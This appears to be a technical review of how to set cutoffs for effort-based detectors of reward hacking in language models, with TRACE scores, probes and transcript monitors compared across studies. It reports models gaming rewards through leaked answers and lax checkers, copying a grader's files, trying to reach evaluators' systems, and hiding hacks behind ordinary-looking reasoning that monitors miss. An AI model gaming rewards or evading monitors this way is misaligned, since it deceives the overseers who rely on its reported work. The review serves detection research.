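# Setting per-prompt cutoffs for flagging low-effort and reward-hacked responses

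## Background: effort, reward hacking and the need for a cutoff

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in training through a loophole, without doing the task the designers intended. Some detectors look for it by measuring how much work went into a response and flagging the response if the amount looks too small. These detectors need a cutoff, and the right cutoff depends on the prompt. Almost no work is normal for a simple sum but very odd for an olympiad problem. Whoever runs the detector must either use one cutoff for all prompts or fit a separate one to each. Designers of school and adult tests have worked for almost thirty years on nearly the same problem, detecting bored test takers who put in too little effort, and several of their methods can be applied to AI models.

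### How a loophole pays

In reinforcement learning, a model writes a response to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the response a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. The scoring procedure cannot directly measure what the designers want, so it measures something close to it, and the resulting score is called the proxy reward. In examples from *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), user ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and passing unit tests (small automatic checks on a program) stands in for code that works.

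A loophole is any way to get a high proxy reward without completing the task. Rogero recalls an early case from a boat-racing game, where the boat went in circles collecting bonus items and never finished the race. Once a model happens to exploit a loophole, training reinforces that behavior exactly as it would reinforce good work, because the algorithm uses only the score.

Loopholes can be in the prompt or in the scoring. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) built both kinds in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* and trained models on them. For the scoring loophole in mathematics, they changed the answer checker to accept any negative number as well as the correct answer. For the prompt loophole, they put the correct answer before the question, where it looked like a problem number.

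One of their prompts begins with the problem number "0.", followed by a puzzle about the most carrots a chess knight can earn if it gets two whenever it lands on a black square and pays one for every move. The trained model's response calculates that the knight earns 128 carrots and pays 126, which leaves 2. It then states that the knight always pays more than it earns, and answers 0. This matches the leaked answer, so the response gets the full reward, even though its reasoning never mentions the problem number.

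The reasoning a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) says such models "show their working". Hacking is explicit when the chain of thought mentions the loophole, and a person or a second model can catch it by reading. It is implicit when the chain of thought looks like ordinary work, as with the knight, which leaves a reader little evidence of the hack.

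Neither openly stated nor implicit reward hacking is rare. Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) ran 13 models on multi-step computer tasks and found that 72% of the hacks came with an openly stated rationale, leaving 28% that a reader of the reasoning would miss. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts, agents named the shortcut or questioned its validity in 59.3% of 681 hacked runs. The two figures measure different things, so they don't give a single rate of implicit hacking, but a monitor that reads only the reasoning would clearly miss many hacks, which effort-based detectors are meant to catch.

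### Why effort might give a hack away

Wang and colleagues start from the premise that exploiting a loophole is often easier than doing the task. If the prompt already contains the answer, the model doesn't need to derive it, even if its response includes many paragraphs of derivation. Response length is therefore a poor guide to effort. Their TRACE score instead measures how early in its reasoning the model could already have obtained the reward.

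There is decent evidence that models hack more when the honest solution takes more work. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent had to pull certain records out of a 50-megabyte log. Doing this honestly takes roughly eight tool calls, but OpenAI's o3 took two, by copying precomputed answers from a file that belonged to the grader. Thaman also made harder variants of the tasks, which kept the same loopholes but raised the median length of a successful honest run from 12 tool calls to 23. The measured hack rate rose for all 13 models, in o3's case from 11.8% to 19.6%, although the rises for models that started near zero were too small to be individually significant. The *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, which counts shortcut answers on tasks where a model must find a rule, shows a similar pattern. GPT-5 Nano, at its medium reasoning setting, gave no shortcut answers on the 250 basic tasks,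 but gave 37 on the 250 easy tasks, 147 on the 250 medium tasks and 184 on the 250 hard tasks.

Wang and colleagues made the loophole harder to exploit. They disguised the leaked answer as a calculation, so that 12 became 3×3+3, and added as many as three such steps. The model learned the hack more slowly with each extra step, but it ended up near the maximum reward in every version. So a hack can take some work and still be worthwhile, as long as it takes less work than the task.

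The premise fails for some hacks. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a cybersecurity test that was impossible to solve because of a configuration mistake. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to reach the institute's evaluation systems. This took a lot of effort, so a detector for low effort, which can at best catch hacks that save work, would not have flagged it. Rogero reports that agents often escalate in this way when someone blocks an easier way to cheat.

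### Three seconds on a test question

Test designers were the first to deal with missing effort. When a test has no consequences for the people taking it, some stop trying and click through. Rios and Deng (2021), in *Does the choice of response time threshold procedure substantially affect inferences*, define a rapid guess as an answer given too quickly for anyone to have read the question, worked it out and picked an option. Wise (2017), in *Rapid‐guessing behavior*, treats very short response times as a sign of disengagement whether or not the test matters to the person. Consistent with this, NWEA, an American maker of school tests, reports in *What happens when test takers disengage* (2019) that accuracy drops sharply when people respond in less than the minimum time needed to read and answer a question.

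The simplest rule is to set one cutoff for every question, such as three seconds, and call any faster answer a rapid guess. The international adult-skills survey PIAAC has used this kind of rule. Rios and Deng object that it ignores how much questions differ. Three seconds is too short to read a long passage, but it may be enough to answer 3 + 4 with full effort.

Choosing a better cutoff for each item helps, but it won't remove every error. The response times of guessers and of people who are trying overlap, so any time cutoff will misclassify some answers, as Holopainen, Metsämuuronen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Misclassification Produced by Rapid-Guessing Identification Methods and Their Suitability Under Various Conditions*. The overlap is a problem wherever people who are trying also answer quickly. *Gauging Misclassification in Rapid Guessing Identification in a Fast-Paced Vocabulary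 Test* compared nine ways of setting the cutoff and found error rates between 8% and 16.4%.

Poor answers help confirm that a test taker was guessing rapidly, because rapid guesses are right only about as often as chance. They don't help identify reward hacking in a model, because a successful hack earns the reward every time. A model's fast failure is usually just a failure, and the response to worry about is one that succeeded with suspiciously little work.

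### Effort and reward together

It helps to sort responses by both effort and reward.

| | Reward earned | Reward not earned |
|---|---|---|
| **Low effort** | An honest answer to an easy prompt, a lucky guess, or a hack that saved work | Giving up, an unlucky guess, or a shortcut that failed |
| **Normal effort** | An honest success, or a laborious hack | An honest failure, or a laborious hack that failed |

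An effort-based detector for reward hacking looks for responses in the top left cell, which also contains many innocent responses, most often because the prompt was easy. In *Self-Commitment Latency*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model 50 grade-school mathematics problems, once without a hint and once with the answer as a hint. They measured effort as the share of its reasoning the model needed before it would reliably give its own final answer. The median share was 73% without the hint and 3% with it. On some easy problems, however, the model settled early in both conditions, so the measure could not tell them apart. Shen and colleagues recommend using the result to rank responses for closer inspection and do not treat it as proof of a hack.

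Guesses are harder to classify. On a question with four options, a model can earn the reward a quarter of the time without reasoning, and *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) classes this as a loophole in its own right. That seems correct for a habit of guessing that training has reinforced, since the model earns reward without doing the task. It seems less correct for a single lucky guess by a model that normally does the work, but both can get the same effort score. In a similar case, Wang and colleagues found that models trained on multiple-choice questions and on a closed-ended logic puzzle relied less on their written reasoning, probably because they were guessing among the candidate answers.

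Giving up belongs in the top right cell. Holopainen and colleagues mention test takers who glance at an item, see that they can't answer it, and then guess. Their response times are longer than those of people who never looked at the item. A model that abandons a hard problem has also put in little effort, but it has gained nothing by doing so. A detector should flag that response if its purpose is to find low effort, but not if its purpose is to find reward hacking.

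So low effort is evidence of a hack but cannot define one. A hack is defined by how the response relates to the intended task, and sometimes the task itself is unclear. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which a prompt told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being tested on "your ability" to play chess. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games. Hoang then added a file that defined the phrase as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, and the model used the engine in none of 5 games. Whether the first 20 games were hacks depends on how one reads "your ability", and measuring effort cannot settle that.

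### Cutoffs, errors and base rates

An effort score is any number meant to show how much work went into a response. A low number means less effort when the score is response time or the share of reasoning that Shen and colleagues measured, but a high number means less effort on the TRACE score. A cutoff flags every response whose score falls on the low-effort side.

The detector can make two kinds of error. A false flag is an honest response, meaning any real attempt at the task, even a failed one, that the detector marks as hacked or low-effort. A missed case is a hacked or low-effort response that the detector leaves unmarked. Because the scores of honest responses overlap with those of hacked and low-effort ones, moving the cutoff to reduce one error will usually increase the other.

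How much a flag is worth also depends on the base rate, the share of responses that really are hacked before anyone applies a detector. Base rates vary enormously. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports tests by the safety company Gray Swan in which GPT-6.2 Astra gamed 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash gamed 62.8%. Take a made-up detector that catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest responses, and give it 1,000 responses at each rate:

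| Base rate | Hacks caught | False flags | Share of flags that are real hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | about 7 | about 50 | 13% |
| 62.8% | about 565 | about 19 | 97% |

The detector is equally good in both rows. In the first row, a person who checks the flags will spend most of their time on honest responses.

The base rate can differ just as sharply between prompts for a single model. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated close to 0% of the time in nearly every environment of one benchmark and substantially in two. Its average was about 10%, which is far from the actual rate in nearly all of the environments. According to research cited by Holopainen and colleagues, rapid guesses make up about 10% of responses on low-stakes tests.

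A single cutoff applies one threshold to every prompt. Wang and colleagues set theirs at the average TRACE score of the initial policy, which is the model before the reinforcement learning they want to monitor, and flag any later response that scores higher. A per-prompt cutoff is a threshold fitted to one prompt. In testing, it is called an item-specific cutoff.

Suppose a response's score is the share of its reasoning the model needs before its answer is settled, so a lower score means less effort. In an invented example, honest responses to a simple sum settle within the first 10% of the reasoning. On a hard geometry problem, honest responses settle between 60% and 90%, and hacked ones between 5% and 20%. A single cutoff of 25% flags every hacked response to the geometry problem, but also every honest response to the sum. Lowering the cutoff to 4% avoids flagging many of the honest responses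 to the sum, but misses every geometry hack. A cutoff of 40% used only for the geometry problem separates its hacked responses from its honest ones.

Setting a separate cutoff for each prompt requires a fair number of responses to that exact prompt and some reason to think that most of them are honest. This is easiest with a clean prompt, one believed to contain no loophole. A separate cutoff still doesn't help with a simple sum such as 3 + 4, because a model that copies a leaked answer settles on it as quickly as a model that adds, so no cutoff on effort can distinguish them.

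## Measuring effort in a model's response

### Why length fails

The easiest effort score to compute is the length of the chain of thought, counted in tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). It is unreliable because a model can write out a derivation it didn't need to reach its answer.

Response length did not reliably indicate reward hacking in two studies. Wang and colleagues tracked response length while training one model with a loophole and one without. Length changed in much the same way for both, while the TRACE score rose sharply only for the model with the loophole. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* reports word counts for responses to mathematics prompts with leaked answers. After five training steps, hacked responses averaged 299 words and honest ones 288. After ten steps, the hacked responses were shorter, at 282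 words against 292.

A long response doesn't show that the problem needed the work, either. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that reasoning models can use thousands of tokens to answer 9900 + 1. On harder questions, longer responses are often less accurate. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested eight model variants on four sets of competition mathematics and graduate science questions and found an average correlation of −0.59 between length and accuracy. A minimum-length cutoff would pass a reward-hacked response with a padded justification and flag an honest, concise one.

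### How TRACE works

TRACE stands for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, where AUC means "area under the curve". For a single response, the procedure is as follows.

1. Take the finished response together with its original prompt, and leave any loophole in place.
2. Keep only the first part of the chain of thought, say 10%. Then add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
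3. Score the forced answer with the proxy reward and average over samples. In mathematics, Wang and colleagues drew five answers with some randomness, so the average could be 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1. In code they drew one answer without randomness and used the share of test cases it passed, or 1 if it exploited a loophole in the scoring.
4. Repeat with larger parts of the reasoning.
5. Plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept, and take the area under the curve.

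If the model can earn the reward from the first few sentences, the curve starts high and the area is large, so a higher score means less effort. Because the cuts are percentages, padding after an honest answer also raises the score.

In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut a model's chain of thought short, forced it to answer, and checked whether that answer matched the one it gave after the full chain. In TRACE, Wang and colleagues use the same forced early answer but check whether it earns the reward. The two tests can give different results when a checker accepts any negative number. A 14-billion-parameter model trained with that loophole gave a negative number at every cut, and each one earned the reward whether or not it matched the others or the final answer.

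The invented responses below use five cuts and five samples per cut.

| Reasoning kept | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response, problem solved | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.325 |
| Hacked response | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.885 |
| Honest response, problem too hard | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.025 |

To get the area, take each gap between neighboring cuts, multiply its width by the average of the rewards at its two ends, and add up the results. For the honest response that solved the problem, this gives

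0.15 × 0 + 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.325.

The hacked response scores 0.15 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.885. The maximum is 0.9 because the first cut is at 10%.

*Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) used these cuts and this formula on 1,000 grade-school word problems, with one forced answer per cut. In one problem, Pamela uses an ounce of sunscreen for every hour outside, spends 4 hours a day outside for 8 days, and buys 8-ounce bottles. When the prompt didn't contain the correct answer, the model's forced answers were wrong until it had its whole explanation, which gives an area of 0.125. When the prompt did contain it, every forced answer was right, and the area was 0.9. Over all 1,000 problems, the median area was 0.375 without the correct answer and 0.9 with it.

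### Effort, success and a visible answer

The response to the problem that was too hard scored 0.025, which shows only that the model hardly ever earned the reward. Although lower scores are meant to indicate more effort, this one doesn't show how hard the model worked. The model might have worked through the whole problem, or settled on a wrong answer in its first sentence. The same ambiguity affects 167 of the 1,000 unaided responses in Shen, Shang and colleagues' study, which scored exactly zero because none of their five forced answers was right.

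Suppose the model earns the reward with probability q when it has all of its reasoning, and reaches a share g(f) of that success rate after a fraction f of the reasoning. The curve is then q × g(f), and the TRACE score is q times the area under g. Only g is related to effort. A model that guesses afresh at every cut on a question with four options has a flat curve at 0.25 and an area of 0.225. Because a lower score is read as more effort, the guesser would appear to have worked harder than the honest response that scored 0.325.

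Scoring only responses that earned the reward partly fixes this. Their curves usually end near 1, so the remaining differences mostly reflect how early the answer was available. This works for finding reward hacking, but not for finding models that gave up.

A large area also doesn't prove that the model used the loophole. In the word-problem experiment, the prompt included the correct answer in a note marked for the teacher only. When Shen, Shang and colleagues forced an answer before the model had written anything, it got 998 of the 1,000 problems right because it could read the note. They then removed the note and forced answers from the partial explanations the model had written with it. At the 10% cut, the share of right answers fell from 99.7% to 12.6%, and the median area fell to 0.375, the same as for unaided responses. Nearly all of the early success had come from the prompt. A detector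 must therefore keep the original prompt when it forces an answer, or it will lose the signal.

To see whether the model depended on the note, they also tried notes with a wrong answer, always the right answer plus one. Accuracy fell from 78.2% to 61.3%, and 272 of the 387 incorrect responses ended with the number from the note. So the notes influenced the model, but it also solved 613 problems despite a wrong note and presumably didn't need a correct one for those. With the correct note in view, 884 of the 1,000 responses still got the maximum score. Many of those responses were probably honest work, even though the model could see the answer.

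This is less of a problem in Wang and colleagues' experiments, because they disguised the leaked answer as a problem number. Models trained without the loophole saw the same prompts and kept low scores, so a high score there reflects a habit the model learned in training. When any model could recognize the hint without training, a high score should be checked with a follow-up test, such as replacing the leaked answer with a wrong one and seeing whether the response changes to match.

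### The published cutoff

Wang and colleagues' detector flags response y to prompt x whenever its TRACE score S(x, y) exceeds a single cutoff T, the initial policy's average score. In their experiments, the TRACE score stays flat when a model trains without a loophole, so the ideal comparison would be a second model trained on the same tasks without the loophole. Nobody monitoring a real training run has such a model, so they use the initial policy, which they assume does not hack. They describe its average as reflecting "normal effort on the easiest problems". If the model later shows less effort than this on harder problems, they classify it as hacking.

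The paper does not specify which prompts and responses enter the average, but two passages suggest an answer. It warns that an initial policy which already exploits leaked answers would raise the cutoff and make the detector less sensitive. That can happen only if the average includes prompts with loopholes, so it was probably calculated from the monitored prompts and not a separate clean set. An untrained model earns rewards mainly on problems it finds easy, so the phrase about the easiest problems makes most sense if successful responses determine the average, either because failures were left out or because they add so little to the total.

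Averaging over all responses instead of only successes can change whether the detector flags an honest response. Suppose the initial policy solves 30% of the prompts, with an average score of 0.40 on its successes and 0.02 on its failures. The average over all responses is then 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.134. The honest response in the table above scores 0.325, so it passes if the cutoff uses the average over successes but gets flagged if it uses the average over all responses. A success rate this low is realistic, since a 3-billion-parameter model in the gradient-fingerprint experiments reached only 48.4% on similar mathematics problems even after clean training. Anyone who reuses the rule should average over the same kind of response that the detector will judge, which for reward hacking means responses that earned the reward.

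### How well TRACE detected hacks

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and a Llama model, with and without loopholes. In mathematics, where the loopholes were the leaked answers and the faulty checker, they had 24,379 training problems and kept 1,498 for validation and detection. In code, they had only 896 training problems. The prompt loophole in code was a full solution included in the prompt, with instructions not to use it and to admit cheating if the model did. The scoring loophole gave full reward to any program containing the keyword "else".

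A response counted as hacked if it earned the training reward but failed once the loophole was closed. Closing the loophole meant replacing a leaked answer with a wrong one or, where the scoring was faulty, restoring the correct checker. The competing detector was a larger language model that used a written rubric to judge from each chain of thought whether the response was a hack. It had 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code.

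The results are F1 scores. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged responses that are hacks, and recall, the share of hacks that the detector flags. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and ranges from 0 to 1. If a detector catches 80 of 100 hacks and also flags 40 honest responses, its precision is 0.67, its recall is 0.80 and its F1 is 0.73. F1 also depends on the share of all responses that are hacks. When half are hacks, a detector that flags everything scores 0.67, so a middling F1 is hard to judge without knowing that share.

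The first experiment pooled rewarded responses from models trained with and without a loophole. In every case, the prompt or checker contained the loophole. TRACE beat the monitor in every setting, by more than 65% in mathematics and more than 30% in code. The monitor did worst on the negative-number loophole, because some models wrote ordinary reasoning and then put a minus sign in front of the final answer. Their forced early answers, however, were already negative. Larger monitors did better, although going from 14 to 72 billion parameters gained little, and monitors had more trouble spotting hacks by stronger models.

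One model, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on the "else" loophole, had to be left out because it stopped writing a chain of thought, which left nothing to truncate. TRACE cannot score such a model, even though skipping the chain of thought is about as little effort as a model can show.

A harder test is to separate the hacked and honest responses of a single model. Wang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model with leaked answers throughout its data, then tested it on prompts with and without the leak. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor, which mostly relied on logical errors in the reasoning. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor scored below 0.1.

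They also put loopholes in only part of the mathematics data, which is more realistic. In one version, about 25% of the problems had leaked answers, all in the olympiad portion. In another, the faulty checker applied to 50% of the problems. TRACE rose above 0.8 once hacking began, and the monitor stayed lower. Solving an olympiad problem honestly normally takes most of the reasoning, so early success on the leaked problems would stand out more than on easy ones.

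The result may be weaker in code because the model does much of the work while writing the program, after the chain of thought. In the published examples, the chain of thought is often just a short numbered plan. Forcing an answer early truncates the plan but still lets the model write the whole program, so an honest response can also succeed early. Partial credit for passing some of the tests would make the curves even harder to tell apart. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

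*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, which shares an author with the TRACE paper, tested TRACE on models partway through training, when hacked and honest responses were still mixed. In mathematics, TRACE reached at most 0.53 in the early steps, compared with at most 0.43 for the monitor. It scored around 0.6 in both code and multiple-choice logic questions, where the monitor scored about 0.1 and 0.4 respectively. TRACE's near-perfect mathematics result therefore seems to depend on the model having already learned the hack thoroughly. The detector is much weaker early in training, when a warning would be most useful.

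The same work used TRACE to choose responses for further training meant to remove hacks. In mathematics, the resulting model solved 35.0% of test problems honestly, compared with 32.0% when responses were chosen at random. In code, the figures were 15.4% and 15.9%. For that code model, TRACE was no better than chance at finding responses worth keeping.

### Other scores that could take a cutoff

Chen and colleagues measure effort inside the model by counting what they call deep-thinking tokens. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. Applying the model's final output step early, after any layer, gives a provisional prediction of the next token. Chen and colleagues compare this prediction with the one from the last layer using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. A token settles at the first layer where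 this distance falls to 0.5 or less. It counts as a deep-thinking token if it settles in roughly the last 15% of layers (layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model). The score is the share of deep-thinking tokens in the response, so a lower score means less effort.

This share had an average correlation of 0.69 with accuracy, and the correlation was positive in 30 of 32 combinations of model and question set. But Chen and colleagues sorted the responses into five groups and correlated the group averages, which hides the scatter between individual responses, and a cutoff has to work on individual responses. They also tested accuracy, not hacking. Low scores went with wrong answers, whereas a hacked response earns the reward. One of their examples is encouraging because the answer "13" settled in earlier layers once it had already appeared in the text, and a leaked answer copied from the prompt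 might settle early in the same way. Wang and colleagues suggest trying the measure on implicit hacking, but neither group has done so.

Another approach uses a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict a model's final answer from the activations for part of its reasoning. The earlier a probe can predict that answer, the less of the written reasoning the model needed. Probes that learned which tokens to weight worked well, while those that read one token at a time did little better than chance, because no single token reliably carries the answer. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on a general-knowledge test and 30% on a set of hard science questions, with similar accuracy.

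A probe of this kind predicts the model's own answer, right or wrong, so unlike the TRACE score, it measures effort separately from success. The share-of-reasoning measure in *Self-Commitment Latency* has the same advantage. But both could miss a loophole that accepts many answers. For example, if a loophole rewards any negative number, a model that plans to give one but hasn't chosen which would look undecided until the end, although it could have earned the reward from the start.

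Other methods train a detector to recognize hacking instead of measuring effort. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned one version of a model on examples of reward hacking and another on ordinary instructions, then trained classifiers to tell their activations apart. They used the same cutoff for every prompt, flagging any response with an average hacking probability of at least 0.5. On models trained on mixed or purely hacking data, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96, measured against GPT-4o's judgments.

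*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which is a different method from TRACE, used 173,561 annotated attempts at programming problems. Its best detector combined activations with features of the finished code and reached an AUC of 0.997 within problems. This AUC is the probability that a hacked attempt scores higher than an honest attempt at the same problem, and is unrelated to the area that TRACE measures. The detector therefore separates the two kinds of attempt almost perfectly on each problem, but this result does not show that the same cutoff would work for every problem.

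The method in "Gradient Fingerprints" computes the change to a model's parameters that would make a given response more likely, then compresses this change into a short list of numbers. It sorts the responses into two clusters and has a judge label 16 examples from each. It reached an F1 of about 0.8 on the code and logic tasks where TRACE got about 0.6.

All three of these hacking detectors need someone to supply or recognize examples of hacking. TRACE does not, which is its main advantage when nobody knows what the loophole is.

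| Score | What it needs | Tested on hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| TRACE score | Forced answers at several cuts, and the training reward | Yes, in mathematics, code and logic |
| Deep-thinking tokens | Internal states from every layer | No |
| Probes for the final answer | Activations, training responses and, so far, a fixed set of answer options | No |
| Gradient fingerprints | Gradients, and labels for 32 examples | Yes, in mathematics, code and logic |
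| Classifiers of Wilhelm and colleagues | Activations from a hacking version and an ordinary version of the model | Yes, on general instructions |
| Detector of Jiang and colleagues | Activations, the finished code and many labeled attempts | Yes, in code |

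## Checking how difficulty shifts the score, and what a single cutoff then does

A single cutoff on an effort score works only if honest responses score about the same on every prompt. Scoring honest responses to easy and hard questions that contain no loophole shows how far the scores move with difficulty.

### Recall questions and science questions

Boppana and colleagues made this kind of comparison, although they were studying whether written reasoning reflects what a model has already concluded, not reward hacking. They tested two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS (120 billion), on two sets of four-option multiple-choice questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly asks for recall. They removed questions with known errors, which left 5,280. GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which usually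 take several steps to answer.

At each point in the reasoning, they used forced answers, their probes, and a monitor to predict which letter, from A to D, the model would choose as its final answer. The monitor was another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the partial reasoning and named the option the model seemed likely to choose, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no sign.

On MMLU-Redux, forced answers and probes predicted the final letter well from the start, and the monitor caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started out much less accurate and improved gradually. Averaged over all positions in the reasoning, the best probe for DeepSeek-R1 was right 88.0% of the time on MMLU-Redux and 67.8% on GPQA-Diamond. This average resembles the area that TRACE measures, so honest responses to MMLU-Redux's recall questions would appear to take less effort than honest responses to GPQA-Diamond's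 science questions. Some of the gap may arise because the probes were trained only on MMLU-Redux, but further training on a few GPQA-Diamond questions barely changed the result.

To measure the contrast, Boppana and colleagues divided the reasoning into 5% steps, smoothed the accuracy curves, and compared the slopes of the probe's and monitor's curves. For DeepSeek-R1, the slopes differed by 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 80% to 95% over the whole reasoning while the monitor's rises from 10% to 90%. The slopes are then 0.15 and 0.80, a difference of 0.65. If the probe's accuracy instead rises from 30% to 90% and the monitor's from 25% to 85%, both slopes are 0.60 and the difference is zero, even though the probe is always 5 points ahead. So on the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, the answer became available to the probe at about the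 same rate as it became clear from the text. On the recall questions in MMLU-Redux, the monitor's accuracy kept rising after the probe's had little room left to improve.

Forced answers, which TRACE relies on, gave almost the same contrast, 0.505 versus 0.010. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with probe figures of 0.435 versus 0.227.

Even the recall questions varied a great deal. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses to MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident of the final answer from the first step and never dropped below that. On a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the model went through all four options three times while the probe's confidence stayed steady. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the model leaned toward the answer for Python 2 until step 38, when it identified the version and switched answers. A cutoff fitted to the whole dataset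 would treat these two prompts the same way.

The type of task also matters. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer before the reasoning began and again after every sentence. The table gives their results for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Task | Responses in which the forced answer never changed |
|---|---|
| Choosing a tool | 97.7% |
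| Multiple-choice questions | 58.6% |
| Writing a search query | 53.5% |
| Mathematics with a numeric answer | 19.4% |

As with the sum 3 + 4, nearly every honest response to the tool-choice prompts would get the lowest possible effort score, so no cutoff could pick out a hacked one.

Even on hard questions, a model can reach its final answer well before it stops reasoning. On three much harder sets, including competition mathematics, Datta and colleagues found that between 32% and 67% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer. Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025) found in *EAT* that the accuracy of forced answers sometimes levels off within the first 10–20% of the token budget, though harder questions take longer. But Xu et al. (2026) report in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* that on tasks that chain several operations, the final answer becomes readable only near the end, and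 earlier signals are coarse.

Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that an early probe may pick up the option a model is about to mention, which need not be the one it will choose. They tested this on an artificial reasoning task, using activations from just before the model first named a wrong candidate. A probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected by chance.

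Han and colleagues also tried to reproduce the early answers on MMLU-Redux with a 7-billion-parameter model and a weaker probe, which was given only 64 tokens at a time. A quarter of the way through the reasoning, the probe was right 29.4% of the time, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. But with a newer model, Qwen3-8B, and a probe given all of the reasoning so far, the probe could decode the final answer before any option letter had appeared. Early answers on easy questions seem to be real, but how early they appear depends on the probe, so a cutoff chosen for one probe may not suit another.

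### Difficulty depends on the model

A question that one model answers from memory may take another model a page of reasoning. Boppana and colleagues repeated the MMLU-Redux test with four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The figures below are again the best probe's accuracy, averaged over all positions in the reasoning.

| Model size (parameters) | Probe accuracy |
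|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.4% |
| 7 billion | 64.5% |
| 14 billion | 71.8% |
| 32 billion | 73.4% |
| 671 billion (DeepSeek-R1 itself) | 88.0% |

The final answer was available earlier in the larger models. The three mid-sized models had similar results. Many of the probes for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models did not work, so the differences between those two models mean little. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports a similar result for small models on grade-school mathematics. On problems they eventually got right, Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters could give the correct answer after the first step less than 5% of the time.

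Model size is only a loose guide, however. Datta and colleagues found no consistent trend with size across their tasks. On numeric mathematics, for example, the forced answer never changed in 19.4%, 20.8% and 18.2% of responses from Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, respectively.

The same model can also score differently when its settings or training change. On Datta and colleagues' numeric problems, GPT-OSS-20B did 39.5% of its reasoning after its last change of answer at the high reasoning setting, and 25.4% at the medium setting. *Concise-9B* (2026) reports that on hard problems, 54% of Qwen3.5-9B's reasoning came after its answer was fixed, compared with 41% for a version trained to be concise. Training can presumably raise scores too. Wang and colleagues warn that if reinforcement learning teaches a model to keep writing after it has the answer, TRACE scores will rise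 on all prompts, even without hacking.

When a model can answer a prompt without writing any reasoning, an honest response will look like low effort, so it helps to know what the model can do this way before choosing a cutoff. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, on 43 benchmarks while preventing them from writing any reasoning before the answer. It recommends that AI companies track this ability and says the tests are cheap to run.

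### The same problem in detectors that read transcripts

A detector that never measures effort can have the same problem. In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) had six language models read prompts and responses and estimate the probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100. The test used 5,021 responses from six public datasets. The researchers used a single cutoff of 0.5 for every model and dataset, flagging a response if the estimate was 50 or more.

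They also reported the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the same measure as the AUC that Jiang and colleagues calculated within each programming problem. It is the chance that a hacked response outscores an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. "Pooled" means that the comparison mixes all the datasets. The table leaves out the sixth detector, Grok 4.1 Fast, which became unavailable before it had scored every dataset.

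| Detector | Pooled AUROC | AUROC within each dataset, averaged | Honest responses flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 0.891 | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% |

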